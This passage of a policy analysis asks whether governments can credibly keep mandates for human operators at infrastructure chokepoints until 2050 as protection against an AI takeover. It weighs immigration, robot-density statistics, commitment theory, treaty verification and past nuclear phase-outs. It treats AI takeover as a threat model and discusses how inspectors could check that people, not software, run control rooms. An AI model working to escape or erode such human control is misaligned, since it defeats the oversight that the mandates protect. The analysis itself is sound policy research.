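Some sensitive jobs are closed to foreigners no matter how many foreign workers a country admits. In September 2026 Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, ruled out recruiting foreign nationals to make up for a shortage of soldiers, according to Japan Today's *Koizumi rejects proposal to recruit foreigners for Self-Defense Forces*. Air traffic controllers in Japan are civil servants and must be Japanese nationals, and those in the United States must be US citizens. A private port or grid company may have more freedom to hire foreigners, but a state worried about sabotage might well extend the same rule to any chokepoint it required humans to run.

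A rule limiting these jobs to citizens would not follow from the purpose of a human-operation mandate, because a foreign dispatcher makes AI systems depend on people just as much as a citizen does. But a foreign government could put pressure on a worker whose family still lives under its control, which is a serious concern if only a few thousand people hold the critical posts.

Even if foreigners cannot do the reserved work, immigration can free citizens to do it. The mandate in the earlier example employed 250,000 operators, and Japan already has about ten times as many foreign employees. If one in ten of them did work that a potential operator would otherwise have done, that would free enough citizens to fill all the operator jobs.

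If foreign workers free citizens from other jobs, those citizens still have to want infrastructure jobs and be able to learn them. Hiring a foreign cook in Japan does not make a Japanese cook willing or able to work as a dispatcher. Foreign workers are likely to help more in sectors that compete with infrastructure operators for the same recruits, as hospitals do with control rooms. Long-term care may be another such sector, and the OECD's 2026 report devotes a chapter to how far foreign workers can relieve its shortages. Foreign carers might also let experienced operators keep working full time instead of looking after a parent.

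Where the law does let foreigners operate a chokepoint, how long they can stay matters. Holders of Type 1 status in Japan may normally remain for five years in total. Suppose a control room with 100 dispatchers recruited only such workers and trained each of them for three years. Each would then work for two years, so the control room would have to train 50 new people a year, which very few employers would do. If dispatchers stayed for thirty years, it would have to train only three or four a year.

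Japan's Type 2 status lets workers bring their families and can lead to permanent residence. Only 7,955 people held it at the end of 2025, though that was about 2.6 times as many as six months earlier. For jobs that require long training, this number is a better sign of Japan's openness than the ceiling of 1.23 million.

### Where the workers would come from

The countries that send workers are ageing too. China once supplied most of Japan's technical interns and now faces one of the largest losses of working-age people in the world. Vietnam, which replaced China as the largest source, has a fertility rate below replacement level. As these countries grow richer and have fewer young people, their workers have less reason to leave.

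Employers have so far responded by recruiting elsewhere. Japanese farms, for example, are turning from Southeast Asia to countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal, according to Japan Today's *South Asian nations emerge as labor sources for Japan's aging farms*. South Asia and Africa will have very many young adults in the 2040s, so the supply of willing workers is unlikely to run out by 2050. But Japan, Korea, Germany and Italy will compete for them, and a country that charges high fees and rarely lets people settle may have to offer higher pay.

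Ageing in Asia therefore makes countries less likely to get as many foreign workers as their laws permit. South Korea could set a quota of 165,000 and still fall well short of it if workers prefer Germany.

### How quickly openness can change

Immigration policy can reverse much faster than a population ages. The United Kingdom admitted about 740,000 permanent immigrants in 2023 and about 296,000 in 2025, a fall of 60 per cent, after its governments tightened the rules for care workers and other groups. Permanent migration to the United States rose by 20 per cent in 2024, mostly because of refugees and others in need of protection, then fell by 14 per cent in 2025 under a new president. A ranking that classed the United States as opening to immigrants in 2024 would have had to class it as closing a year later.

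Japan turned toward restriction just as quickly. When Takaichi ran for her party's leadership in September 2025, she was cautious about limiting foreign workers, while her rival Koizumi called for restrictions, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Leader Candidate Koizumi Calls for Curbs on Foreign Labor* (2025). Within a year, Takaichi's government was studying a limit. The rise of Sanseito, a nationalist party that gained 5.6 million votes between 2022 and 2025, had put pressure on conservatives in many districts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Political Realignment and the 2026 Japanese Election*.

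New rules can also reduce arrivals quickly. Japan Today's *The figures show that the requirements are not realistic for foreigners* reports that arrivals on Japan's business manager visa fell by about 80 per cent in the year after the government tightened the requirements.

Openness can also increase when employers are desperate for workers. Japan created its skilled worker programme because of labour shortages and later more than doubled the number of places. A country that looks closed in 2026 might admit more foreign workers in the 2030s because of the same shortages that would tempt it to drop a mandate for human operators. Japan must hold at least five more general elections before 2050, and any of them could make its policy more or less open.

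Projecting a country's current quota or latest change in admissions to 2050 would therefore be little better than guessing. The number of foreigners already settled there is a steadier guide. If Germany stopped all immigration tomorrow, it would still have millions of foreign-born workers in the 2040s, whereas Korea and Japan would have relatively few. A 25-year-old who moves to Germany in 2026 and stays will be 49 in 2050 and may work for another sixteen years, while one who goes to Japan with Type 1 status will normally have to leave by 2031 unless they qualify for another visa.

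## Robot density and what it measures

Employers that cannot find workers at home or abroad may buy machines instead. Robot density measures how far a country's factories have done so. It is the number of industrial robots in use for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing:

robot density = 10,000 × (industrial robots in use) ÷ (people employed in manufacturing)

A country with 50,000 robots and 2 million factory workers has a density of 250 robots per 10,000 workers. These figures usually come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that surveys robot suppliers worldwide. The IFR released its figures for 2024 in April 2026 and those for 2025 in November, in *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, a report in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas,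 gives the main numbers for 2025. The column for 2023 comes from the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024).

| Country | 2023, as first published | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
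| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

Italy and Spain were in the top 20 in 2024. They ranked below Switzerland, which was tenth with 294, and above China, which had 166, so their densities were between those two figures.

Korea's reported robot density rose by a fifth in 2024 and fell by an eighth in 2025. Korean factories have installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, so their total stock can hardly have swung that much. If the stock had stayed the same, factory employment would have had to fall by 17 per cent and then rise by 14 per cent. A revision to the data seems more likely. Korea leads by a wide margin in any case, but the often quoted figure of 1,220 may be too high.

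Density also depends on what a country makes. Korea specialises in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots. If car plants everywhere had 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and food factories had 100, a country with 40 per cent of its factory workers in car plants and the rest in food would have a density of 660. A country with 10 per cent in car plants would have a density of 240, even if it were just as short of workers. Closing clothing factories, which use few robots, would also raise a country's density without adding any robots.

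### How China fell from third to 22nd

The IFR ranked China third in the world for robots per factory worker in 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan, but 22nd in 2024. The ranking fell because the IFR had started using new employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which counted far more factory workers. Chinese factories had about 2 million robots in 2024, the largest stock of any country and about 4.5 times Japan's, and had installed 295,000 of them that year.

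According to the IFR, the new figure of 166 was 17 per cent higher than a year earlier. That implies a density of about 142 for 2023, instead of the published 470. If the number of robots was the same in both calculations, the new count of workers must be about 3.3 times the old one. For 2024, the two counts give:

old count: 10,000 × 2,000,000 ÷ 36,400,000 ≈ 550

new count: 10,000 × 2,000,000 ÷ 120,500,000 ≈ 166

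The employment figures here are rough because they rely on the rounded stock of 2 million, but they show that the old count left out about 70 per cent of the workers in the new one. China would still have ranked third under the old count.

China has so many factory workers that the revision also lowered the world average, from 162 to 132. The IFR called the 2025 average of 152 a record, as it had called 162 a record two years earlier.

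*IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Aaron Prather, a robotics specialist at the standards body ASTM International, who welcomed the change as a correction based on better data. Jeff Burnstein, who heads an American automation association, expects China to climb quickly from its new position. China reached 19th place in 2025, after its robot density grew by 147 per cent in five years. If density in China and Germany kept growing at the latest rates, China would pass Germany in about eight years. It may take longer, because growth tends to slow as density rises, according to Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis.

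China's low robot density and huge robot stock are both accurate, but they measure different things. The density of 193 suggests that Chinese factories still rely on people for much of their work, yet China can also supply robots on a large scale. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, and that Chinese manufacturers made 195,000 of them. The government's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system, according to IFR's *Press Releases*. A ranking based on density alone would leave out China's capacity to make robots and its plans for them, and China's place in it would depend heavily on which year's report it used.

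### Whether ageing leads to robots

Robot density is a useful sign of labour shortage only if shortages lead employers to buy robots. The best-known evidence that they do is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021), which compares 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 using the IFR's robot counts, UN population data and employment figures from the International Labour Organization.

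They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The last years were still forecasts, but a robot lasts about 12 years, so a factory that buys one has to think ahead. Their main equation is

Δ*R*/*L* = *β* × ageing + controls + error

where Δ*R* is the average yearly increase in a country's robots and *L* is the number of industrial workers it had in 1990, in thousands. The controls include income, population, schooling and region. Because *L* comes from 1990 labour data rather than from the IFR's densities, the recent Chinese revision does not undermine the result.

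By this measure of ageing, Germany aged by about 0.2 more than the United States. Multiplied by the *β* estimate of 0.73, that gives about 0.15 extra robots per thousand workers each year, or three over the whole period, which is half the difference between the two countries. *Study*, a summary by MIT News at Acemoglu's university, puts the share at 80 per cent, but the published paper supports the lower figure.

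Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in how fast they adopted robots. The number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-ageing half of the sample and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

This pattern could arise even if ageing did not cause automation. For example, young workers may leave a country whose factories are replacing people with robots, which would make the remaining population older. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984, which came too early to be a response to the robots of the 2000s, to predict how much each country would age. They then tested whether this predicted ageing was associated with robots. The estimate hardly changed, at 0.78. It also held in several checks on the influence of Korea, which was both ageing fastest and adopting the most robots.

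One explanation for why ageing countries use more robots is a shortage of middle-aged and younger workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. If such a worker costs €50,000 a year and a robot that does the same job costs €55,000, the factory keeps the worker. If the shortage raises the worker's cost to €58,000, the factory buys the robot. Ageing increased the use of robots more in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers and had more tasks that robots could do. It had no such effect on the use of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which help workers more than they replace them.

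The study leaves out Japan, because the IFR used to count some other machines there as robots and stopped doing so in 2000. The result is less certain for comparisons within countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo split the period in 2005 and tested whether each country adopted robots faster in the half when it aged faster. The estimates were still positive, but their 95 per cent margins of error included zero.

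Other research mostly supports this. Ana Abeliansky and Klaus Prettner independently found that countries with slower population growth adopted robots faster, though Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a population's age mix matters rather than its growth. They also cite two American studies of immigration. In one, metal and equipment factories automated more in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. In the other, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could handle more easily after the government shut out Mexican seasonal workers. A country closed to foreign workers might therefore automate more, whatever its age mix.

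The latest installation figures do not fit the pattern well. In 2025 robot installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan, 15 per cent in Spain, 11 per cent in Italy and 8 per cent in Germany. They rose by 12 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in India, which have younger populations. One year is weak evidence, since carmakers buy many robots at once when they build new plants. But Japan has roughly 440,000 robots, and if each lasts 12 years, it needs about 37,000 new ones a year to maintain that number. It installed 36,219 in 2025. Japan is therefore buying barely enough robots to replace those it has, even though its population is one of the oldest in the world and its employers complain of labour shortages.

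The level of robot density doesn't always match the age of a country's population either. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) gives Sweden 392 robots per 10,000 factory workers, Denmark 352 and Finland 183, although Finland has the oldest population of the three. Italy and Spain are ageing much faster than the United States but have fewer robots per worker. Ageing probably encourages automation over decades. But other causes account for 65 per cent of the variation, so nobody could work out from a country's robot density how short of workers it is.

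### Whether robots make a mandate harder to keep

A country with a very high robot density might abandon human operators sooner, because it has machines to replace them and an industry eager to sell more. But it might instead keep them longer, because robots that do factory work leave more people available to work in control rooms.

Korea is a poor example of a country with a strong robot industry. NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026) reports 2025 competitiveness scores for six countries' industrial robot makers from the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state research body.

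| Country | Robot density, 2025 | Score of its robot industry |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 452 | 95.5 |
| Germany | 469 | 88.4 |
| United States | 323 | 80.6 |
| Switzerland | 294 (2024) | 79.5 |
| China | 193 | 79.4 |
| South Korea | 1,066 | 72.9 |

Of the six countries, Korea uses the most robots per worker but has the weakest robot industry. Korean suppliers provide only 44 per cent of core parts, such as gears, motors and sensors, and 97.9 per cent of the country's 2,509 robot businesses are small or medium-sized. The other five countries rank in the same order by density as by industrial strength, except that Japan and Germany swap places. Six countries are too few to establish a rule, and Korea, the exception, is the country where the question matters most.

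A strong industry might still put pressure on a government. Hitachi, for example, already promotes infrastructure robots as an answer to Japan's labour shortage. But a country can also be tempted by foreign machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that fast-ageing countries export more automation technology, which spreads to the rest of the world. In the cost formula, this would lower *a*, the price of the substitute, in young countries too.

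Most industrial robots are poorly suited to replacing the people who run critical infrastructure. Software could replace a power grid dispatcher, but a robot arm that welds car doors could not. A country with many robots does have engineers who know how to install and maintain them. That expertise could help it automate port cranes or repairs, but it is little help in automating a control room.

The finding about computers suggests a similar gap. Ageing encouraged factories to replace manual workers, but control-room work is mostly mental, and older dispatchers can keep doing it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism is more likely to apply to the crews who maintain power lines and water mains. They note that utilities and construction, like heavy manufacturing, rely heavily on middle-aged workers. These employers would have a strong reason to automate if capable machines were available.

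The more hopeful argument, that robots free people to work in infrastructure, holds only if the factories would otherwise have found workers. Acemoglu suggests that German robots mostly made up for missing workers, while American robots displaced more people who already had jobs. A robot that fills a post nobody applied for frees no one to work in a control room, but it does stop the factory from competing for the next applicant, which keeps down *w*, the pay that operators can demand.

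Japan has about 10 million factory workers, so raising its robot density from 452 per 10,000 workers to Korea's 1,066 would take about 614,000 more robots. If each robot did the work of two people, an assumption made here for illustration, they would replace 1.23 million workers. The Recruit Works Institute expects Japan to be short of 1.12 million factory and machine maintenance workers in 2040, so even Korean levels of automation would do little more than cover the factories' own shortage. Japan is also buying robots far too slowly to reach that level by then.

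In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing still raises the wages of middle-aged workers after employers have responded by automating, so robots would relieve only some of the pressure on pay. A high robot density may therefore reflect a long-standing labour shortage rather than a solved one.

Factory workers who lost their jobs to robots would be used to manual work and machinery, so they might be better suited to crane driving or repairs than displaced office workers.

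High robot density therefore seems to be weak evidence either way about whether a country can keep a mandate. It is most informative about jobs in ports and repair crews, where the two effects oppose each other. Counting every extra robot as extra pressure to automate infrastructure would heavily penalize Korea for having large car and electronics industries.

### Measuring infrastructure instead of factories

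Robot density compares the number of industrial robots in factories with the number of manufacturing workers, so it leaves out infrastructure. It doesn't count automated cranes at container ports or the software that opens valves at waterworks. A country could therefore have no human operators in its power stations and still have a robot density of zero.

The number of factory robots in a country is not yet a good proxy for its use of machines elsewhere. The Polytechnic University of Milan found that 28 per cent of Italian companies use robots, almost entirely for core industrial work such as processing, moving and assembling goods, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. The researchers expect new uses over the next three years, including surveillance and work in dangerous places. Professional service robots, which include machines for transporting goods and cleaning buildings,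 are a separate category. Their sales grew by 24 per cent in 2025, to almost 250,000, while sales of industrial robots grew by 11 per cent, according to NewsTomato.

A better measure would be the share of infrastructure that already runs without a human operator:

unattended share = 100 × (capacity that runs with no human operator) ÷ (total capacity)

Capacity could be measured in megawatts for power stations, containers for ports and passengers for railways. Counting plants instead would give a village pumping station as much weight as one that supplies a capital city.

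A facility is unattended only if nobody operates it, either on site or remotely. Suppose a country has 100 pumping stations of equal size. Twenty have staff on site, people in a central control room operate another seventy, and software runs the last ten. Eighty stations are empty, but the unattended share is only 10 per cent. A human-operation mandate could leave the seventy remotely operated stations as they are, just as Berlin's railway can run many signals from one operations centre. It would require new operators for the ten stations run by software.

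The share of critical infrastructure that software already runs has a clearer meaning than robot density. If software runs half of a country's water supply, it has been shown to work in place of people, and the water companies know what it costs. They may also have lost the staff who could take over. A mandate for human operators would then have to reverse automation, which is likely to be harder than preventing it. If people still operate nearly everything, the mandate would change very little at first.

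Researchers could start with systems that are easy to observe, such as driverless metro lines and automated container terminals. Power and water companies may be less willing to reveal which sites have no operator, because a list of them would help a saboteur. The comparison would also have to allow for differences between systems. A country with many small hydroelectric stations might have automated them decades ago because they were remote, but still rely on people to run its national grid.

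## When a promise to keep human operators is credible

When a government decides whether to keep a promise to require human operators, it considers what the requirement is worth to it and what would happen if it broke its word, as well as what the requirement costs. The third and last premise of the argument for judging countries by their labour statistics covers only the cost. It holds that the more the requirement costs a state, the less credible the state's promise to keep it.

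A promise to keep people operating the chokepoints until 2050 is credible only if, in every year *t* until then,

*C*<sub>t</sub> < *B*<sub>t</sub> + *P*<sub>t</sub>

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the mandate, made up of extra wages, damage from empty posts and any growth the country gives up. *B* is the benefit the state would lose by dropping the mandate, mainly protection from an AI takeover. *P* is the penalty for breaking the promise, such as compensation payments, strikes, lost elections or retaliation by other states.

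Suppose the mandate costs one country €15 billion a year, brings benefits worth €10 billion and carries a penalty of €8 billion for breaking it. The government keeps the mandate because dropping it would lose €18 billion in benefits and penalties. In another country the mandate costs €5 billion, but the benefit is €3 billion and the penalty €1 billion, so the government drops it and loses only €4 billion. The second country's promise is less credible even though it costs less to keep, so Premise 3 holds only between countries with similar benefits and penalties.

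The condition must hold every year because costs can rise. If the cost in the €15 billion country grew by 2 per cent a year from 2027 while the benefit and penalty stayed the same, it would pass €18 billion in 2037. Other states could work this out in advance, so they would have little reason to rely on the promise for the 2040s. A government that looks ahead might keep its trained dispatchers through one or two expensive years because it could not quickly replace them, but a government facing an election in such a year might dismiss them.

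The benefit is much harder to estimate than the cost. If a government values avoiding a catastrophe at €10 trillion and thinks the mandate cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, *B* is €10 billion. If it thinks the cut is 0.01 points, *B* is €1 billion. Forecasters disagree about AI by at least a factor of ten, whereas the severe labour shortage in the earlier example raised the cost only from €15 billion to €19 billion. A government's beliefs about AI could therefore matter more than the age of its population.

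### Why a good plan can unravel

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may have good reason to abandon a plan that was the best available when the government chose it. They call a policy consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one given what has already happened, assuming later choices follow the same principle. The best overall plan is often not consistent in this sense.

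Their simplest model has two periods. Let *π*₂ be the government's policy in the later period, *x*₁ what people decide in the earlier one and *S* the welfare of society. People in the earlier period try to predict *π*₂ and act on their prediction. The best plan satisfies

(effect of *π*₂ on *S* with *x*₁ fixed) + (effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of *x*₁ on *S*) = 0

By the later period, *x*₁ is already fixed, so the government leaves out the product after the plus sign and usually chooses a different policy. The two policies are the same only if people ignore the future policy or if their earlier decisions don't affect welfare.

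Kydland and Prescott give the example of houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, and nobody would if they believed the government would never pay for dams. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build there and the government then builds the dams.

Similarly, the owner of a new container terminal who expects the state to give up its mandate could order cranes with no driver's cab and leave out the control room. Once the terminal is finished, putting human operators in it would mean rebuilding it, so the government grants an exemption. A mandate would be easier to keep if it prohibited new plants that people cannot run, just as a law against building in the flood plain would prevent the problem there.

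In Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, society would gain by letting everyone copy an invention once it exists, but inventors who expected that would invent less. A mandate similarly depends on people who spend years learning to run a grid. A 25-year-old who takes a three-year course could then work for 37 years, but if the mandate seems likely to end ten years after the course, only ten of those years look safe. Fewer people would apply, and posts would stay empty. Doubts about the mandate would therefore make its repeal more likely, because the empty posts would raise its cost and give the government more reason to drop it.

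Even a far-sighted government can face this problem. Kydland and Prescott's policymakers take the whole future into account, but nothing makes them consider how expectations of their choice affected people's earlier decisions. The scientific background to their Nobel Prize (2004) lists taxes and monetary policy among the decisions it affects. Many countries have dealt with the problem in monetary policy by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. A state could likewise allow only an independent safety regulator to grant exemptions from the mandate, although parliament could still change the regulator's powers.

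### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling says in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

A state could make its promise harder to break by installing control-room switches that only work by hand, because automating the grid would then require years of construction. It could also write the mandate into its constitution. A later parliamentary majority can repeal an ordinary law, but changing Germany's constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers. A minister who cannot grant exemptions is also in a stronger position when a port company asks for one.

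A state that cannot break its promise also cannot correct a mistake. It might learn that the mandate protects nobody, or an epidemic might leave its control rooms without staff. An emergency clause would help, but a government short of dispatchers could invoke it by calling the shortage an emergency.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a commitment believable. They can sink costs by paying for something at the start, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they fail to follow through, typically from voters and rivals at home.

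Suppose a state spends €2 billion on colleges for dispatchers. That money will be gone by 2040 whether or not the state keeps its mandate, so it adds nothing to *P*. If the state instead deposits €2 billion with a group of other countries, which keep the money if it drops the mandate, *P* will still be €2 billion higher in 2040. The spending on colleges is some evidence that the government cares about the mandate, because a government that did not care would be unlikely to pay for them.

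In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He admits that real governments do not always behave as the model predicts. Fearon applies the model to long-term strategy as well as to crises, but tying hands could be hard to sustain for a mandate that has to remain convincing for 25 years, because most of the politicians who tied their hands would have retired long before the end.

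Paying colleges to train dispatchers makes a mandate for human operators cheaper to keep. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek, classes this kind of spending as a reducible cost, which a state pays at the start but can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. If that result carries over to governments, training operators could be one of the cheaper ways to make a mandate believable.

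### Who would punish a breach

Courts can make a government pay for reversing a policy, but mostly when someone has lost property. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, then reversed the decision a few months later. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the owners deserved compensation for some of their losses, including investments they had made while the extension was law. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. If a state dropped a human-operation mandate, the companies would save money. Dispatchers might sue over their jobs, but it is hard to see who could claim compensation for losing protection from an AI takeover, since that protection is nobody's property.

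Judges have occasionally gone further. In 2021 the same German court ordered parliament to plan emission cuts beyond 2030, because delay would later restrict the freedom of today's young people. A similar argument could support a mandate if a court accepted that AI posed a comparable danger.

Voters can't punish a government for breaking its promise to keep human operators if they don't notice the change. Households would see no difference if software replaced the dispatchers who run the grid, except that electricity might get cheaper. Some voters might even punish a government for keeping the mandate, for example if they blamed the mandate for a shortage of carers.

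Unions are more likely to notice a broken promise and can respond immediately. About 45,000 American dockworkers shut East and Gulf Coast ports for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment that works without any human involvement. The United States, which has a fairly young population, therefore has something close to a human-operation mandate at a chokepoint, although no legislature passed it.

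However, a union protects its members' living standards, so employers can win its consent to automation by offering better terms. On the American west coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automated terminals in its 2008 contract in return for such terms, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several. A union also loses power as its members control less of the work, because a strike by the last few crane drivers may not close a port.

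Treaties could add a penalty from abroad. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) describes two main ways institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A treaty requiring human operators would be a signal if it only showed the good intentions of the governments that signed it. To bind later governments, it would need a penalty that the other members would actually impose.

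They would also have to know about the breach. If inspectors have a probability *d* of discovering it and the penalty is then *F*, the expected penalty is only

*P* = *d* × *F*

Suppose a mandate costs €1 billion a year and brings benefits worth €0.5 billion, for a net cost of €0.5 billion. If the fine for a breach is €5 billion but inspectors would discover a breach only one time in twenty, *P* is €0.25 billion. The government then gains by cheating, even though the fine is ten times that net cost.

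Nuclear treaties have relied on physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They argue that no comparable test yet exists for AI systems, because methods for studying the inside of a model do not give results that all experts would accept.

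A human-operation mandate partly avoids this problem, because inspectors would check the control room and not the model. They can count the people on a shift and look at their certificates, but they would find it harder to tell whether those people are operating the grid or only accepting whatever the software recommends. To test this, inspectors could turn off the recommendations for a day without warning and see whether the staff could manage. States would probably resist letting foreigners do this to their power supply, but they might let engineers visit one another's control rooms. Fujimoto and Benz discuss such confidence-building measures, which increase openness without setting limits.

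Even when inspectors can check compliance, treaties do not last forever. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, fifteen years after it took effect. A treaty mandating human operators, if signed in 2027, would need to last 23 years to reach 2050.

### When a state expects its rival to defect

The benefit of a mandate depends on what other countries do. If one large country dropped its mandate, the others could lose much of the protection they were paying for. Their costs could also rise, for example if their ports still paid crane drivers and lost traffic to that country. The amounts below, in billions of euros a year, are invented.

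| For a state with a mandate | Rival keeps its mandate | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 5 |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | 15 | 19 |
| Net gain from keeping the promise | 8 | −11 |

This state wants to keep its mandate if its rival keeps its own, and to drop it if its rival drops its own. If the probability that the rival keeps its mandate is *p*, keeping the promise is the better choice when 8*p* is greater than 11(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 58 per cent. Both states could therefore honour their promises for decades, or both could drop them because each expected the other to do so, even if neither wanted automation.

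When more countries are involved, each government needs more confidence that the others will keep their promises. Suppose five large countries adopt mandates and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its own, independently of the others. The chance that the other four all keep theirs is 66 per cent, which is still high enough for a government to keep its own. If each has an 80 per cent chance, that figure falls to 41 per cent, and every government has a reason to leave. A country with plenty of workers might then abandon a mandate that costs it little because it doubts that a country with few workers will keep its own.

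A penalty above €14 billion would make the state in the example keep its promise whatever its rival did. But treaties usually release their members once another member has seriously broken the terms, so the penalty could disappear if the rival broke the treaty first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to face strong pressure to defect. States have no authority above them, so each looks after its own strength. AI could also turn capital into labour, making a country with many AI chips richer than its rivals. They argue that the threat of sabotage might restrain a state that tried to dominate others through AI. But sabotage would be a dangerous penalty for breaking a mandate to keep human operators, because the target would be a power grid or port that millions of people depend on. States probably wouldn't believe the threat either.

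### Rules that states have kept and broken

No country has promised for decades to keep people at its chokepoints, but several have adopted other costly rules.

| Rule | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: end nuclear power | 2002, and again in 2011 | Completed in April 2023 |
| Italy: no nuclear power | 1987 | Law for a return passed in September 2026 |
| South Korea: gradual end to nuclear power | 2017 | Reversed in 2022 |
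| Japan: no nuclear power by the end of the 2030s | 2012 | Abandoned by 2014 |
| Japan: limit on truck drivers' overtime | 2024 | Took effect after five extra years to prepare |
| Japan: halt on new foreign restaurant workers | April 2026 | Partial relaxation planned for April 2027 |

All four countries that planned to give up nuclear power import most of their energy, so the decision was expensive for each of them. Germany first legislated for a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government broke that promise in 2010 by extending the plants' lives, but reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and set the end of 2022 as the deadline. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany let its last three reactors run three and a half months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023.

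Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last two plants closed in 1990. The government later tried to revive the programme, but 94 per cent of voters rejected new reactors in June 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. Opinion then became more favourable, and on 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that lets the government write new rules for nuclear power. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni cited energy security and less dependence on other countries, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega*.

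Italy's new nuclear law does not authorise any plant or choose a site, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains. The government has twelve months from the law's entry into force to issue the detailed rules, and the energy minister has mentioned 2033 or 2034 for the first plants. Even on that schedule, Italy will have gone more than forty years without producing nuclear power.

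Korea's nuclear phase-out policy lasted only five years. President Moon Jae-in announced in 2017 that the country would cancel planned reactors and close old ones at the end of their design lives, citing Fukushima and the large population near Korean plants. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed the policy in 2022 to support energy security and the nuclear industry. Yoon could do this easily because Moon had relied on government plans instead of a law, and most of the reactors were still running.

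Japan's government decided in September 2012 to aim to end nuclear power during the 2030s. Business groups objected, and the cabinet never adopted the full plan. The governing party lost an election that December. In 2014 the new government, worried about the cost of imported fuel, again called nuclear power an important source of electricity. The first reactor to restart under new safety rules did so in 2015.

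These cases suggest that cost alone did not decide whether a rule survived. Germany and Italy, which backed their decisions with laws or referendums, closed their nuclear plants, while Korea and Japan relied on government plans and kept most of theirs. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of cost and legal backing from other causes, such as the strength of Germany's anti-nuclear movement.

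A mandate for human operators would probably be easier to break than a nuclear phase-out. Once a country has dismantled its reactors, it needs years to replace them. It could install the software that a mandate excluded much faster, and companies abroad would keep improving that software in the meantime. A company might also secretly let software run a control room, whereas nobody could hide a large nuclear plant for long. Germany and Italy acted against nuclear power after widely publicized accidents. Support for a mandate might stay weak unless an AI system caused a disaster, and one big enough to change opinion might come too late.

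Japan's overtime limit is closer to a mandate, because it makes a labour shortage worse for the sake of another goal. A 2018 law limited overtime in most occupations but exempted truck drivers until April 2024, when it capped their overtime at 960 hours a year. The government warned that without countermeasures the country would lack 14 per cent of the transport capacity it needed in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2030, yet it let the limit take effect. Employers who break it risk a fine of up to ¥300,000 or six months in prison.

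Japan's overtime limit protects truck drivers from death by overwork, so they have a reason to report violations. A mandate to keep human operators would give those operators a similar reason, because it would protect their jobs. But Japan also responded to its driver shortage by testing driverless trucks on a motorway between Tokyo and Nagoya. A mandate at ports or in control rooms would rule out replacing workers with machines, which makes it harder to keep than the overtime limit.

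Japan at first kept to its limit on foreign restaurant workers, then found a way around part of it. In January 2026, officials set the limit at 50,000 workers with basic-level skilled status, and about 46,000 already held that status in February. The law requires a halt when the number is likely to pass the limit, so Japan's Ministry of Justice announced on 27 March that it would refuse most applications received from 13 April. This was the first such restriction under the current limit, according to The Star's *Japan freezes new visa applications for foreign restaurant workers as quota nears* (2026).

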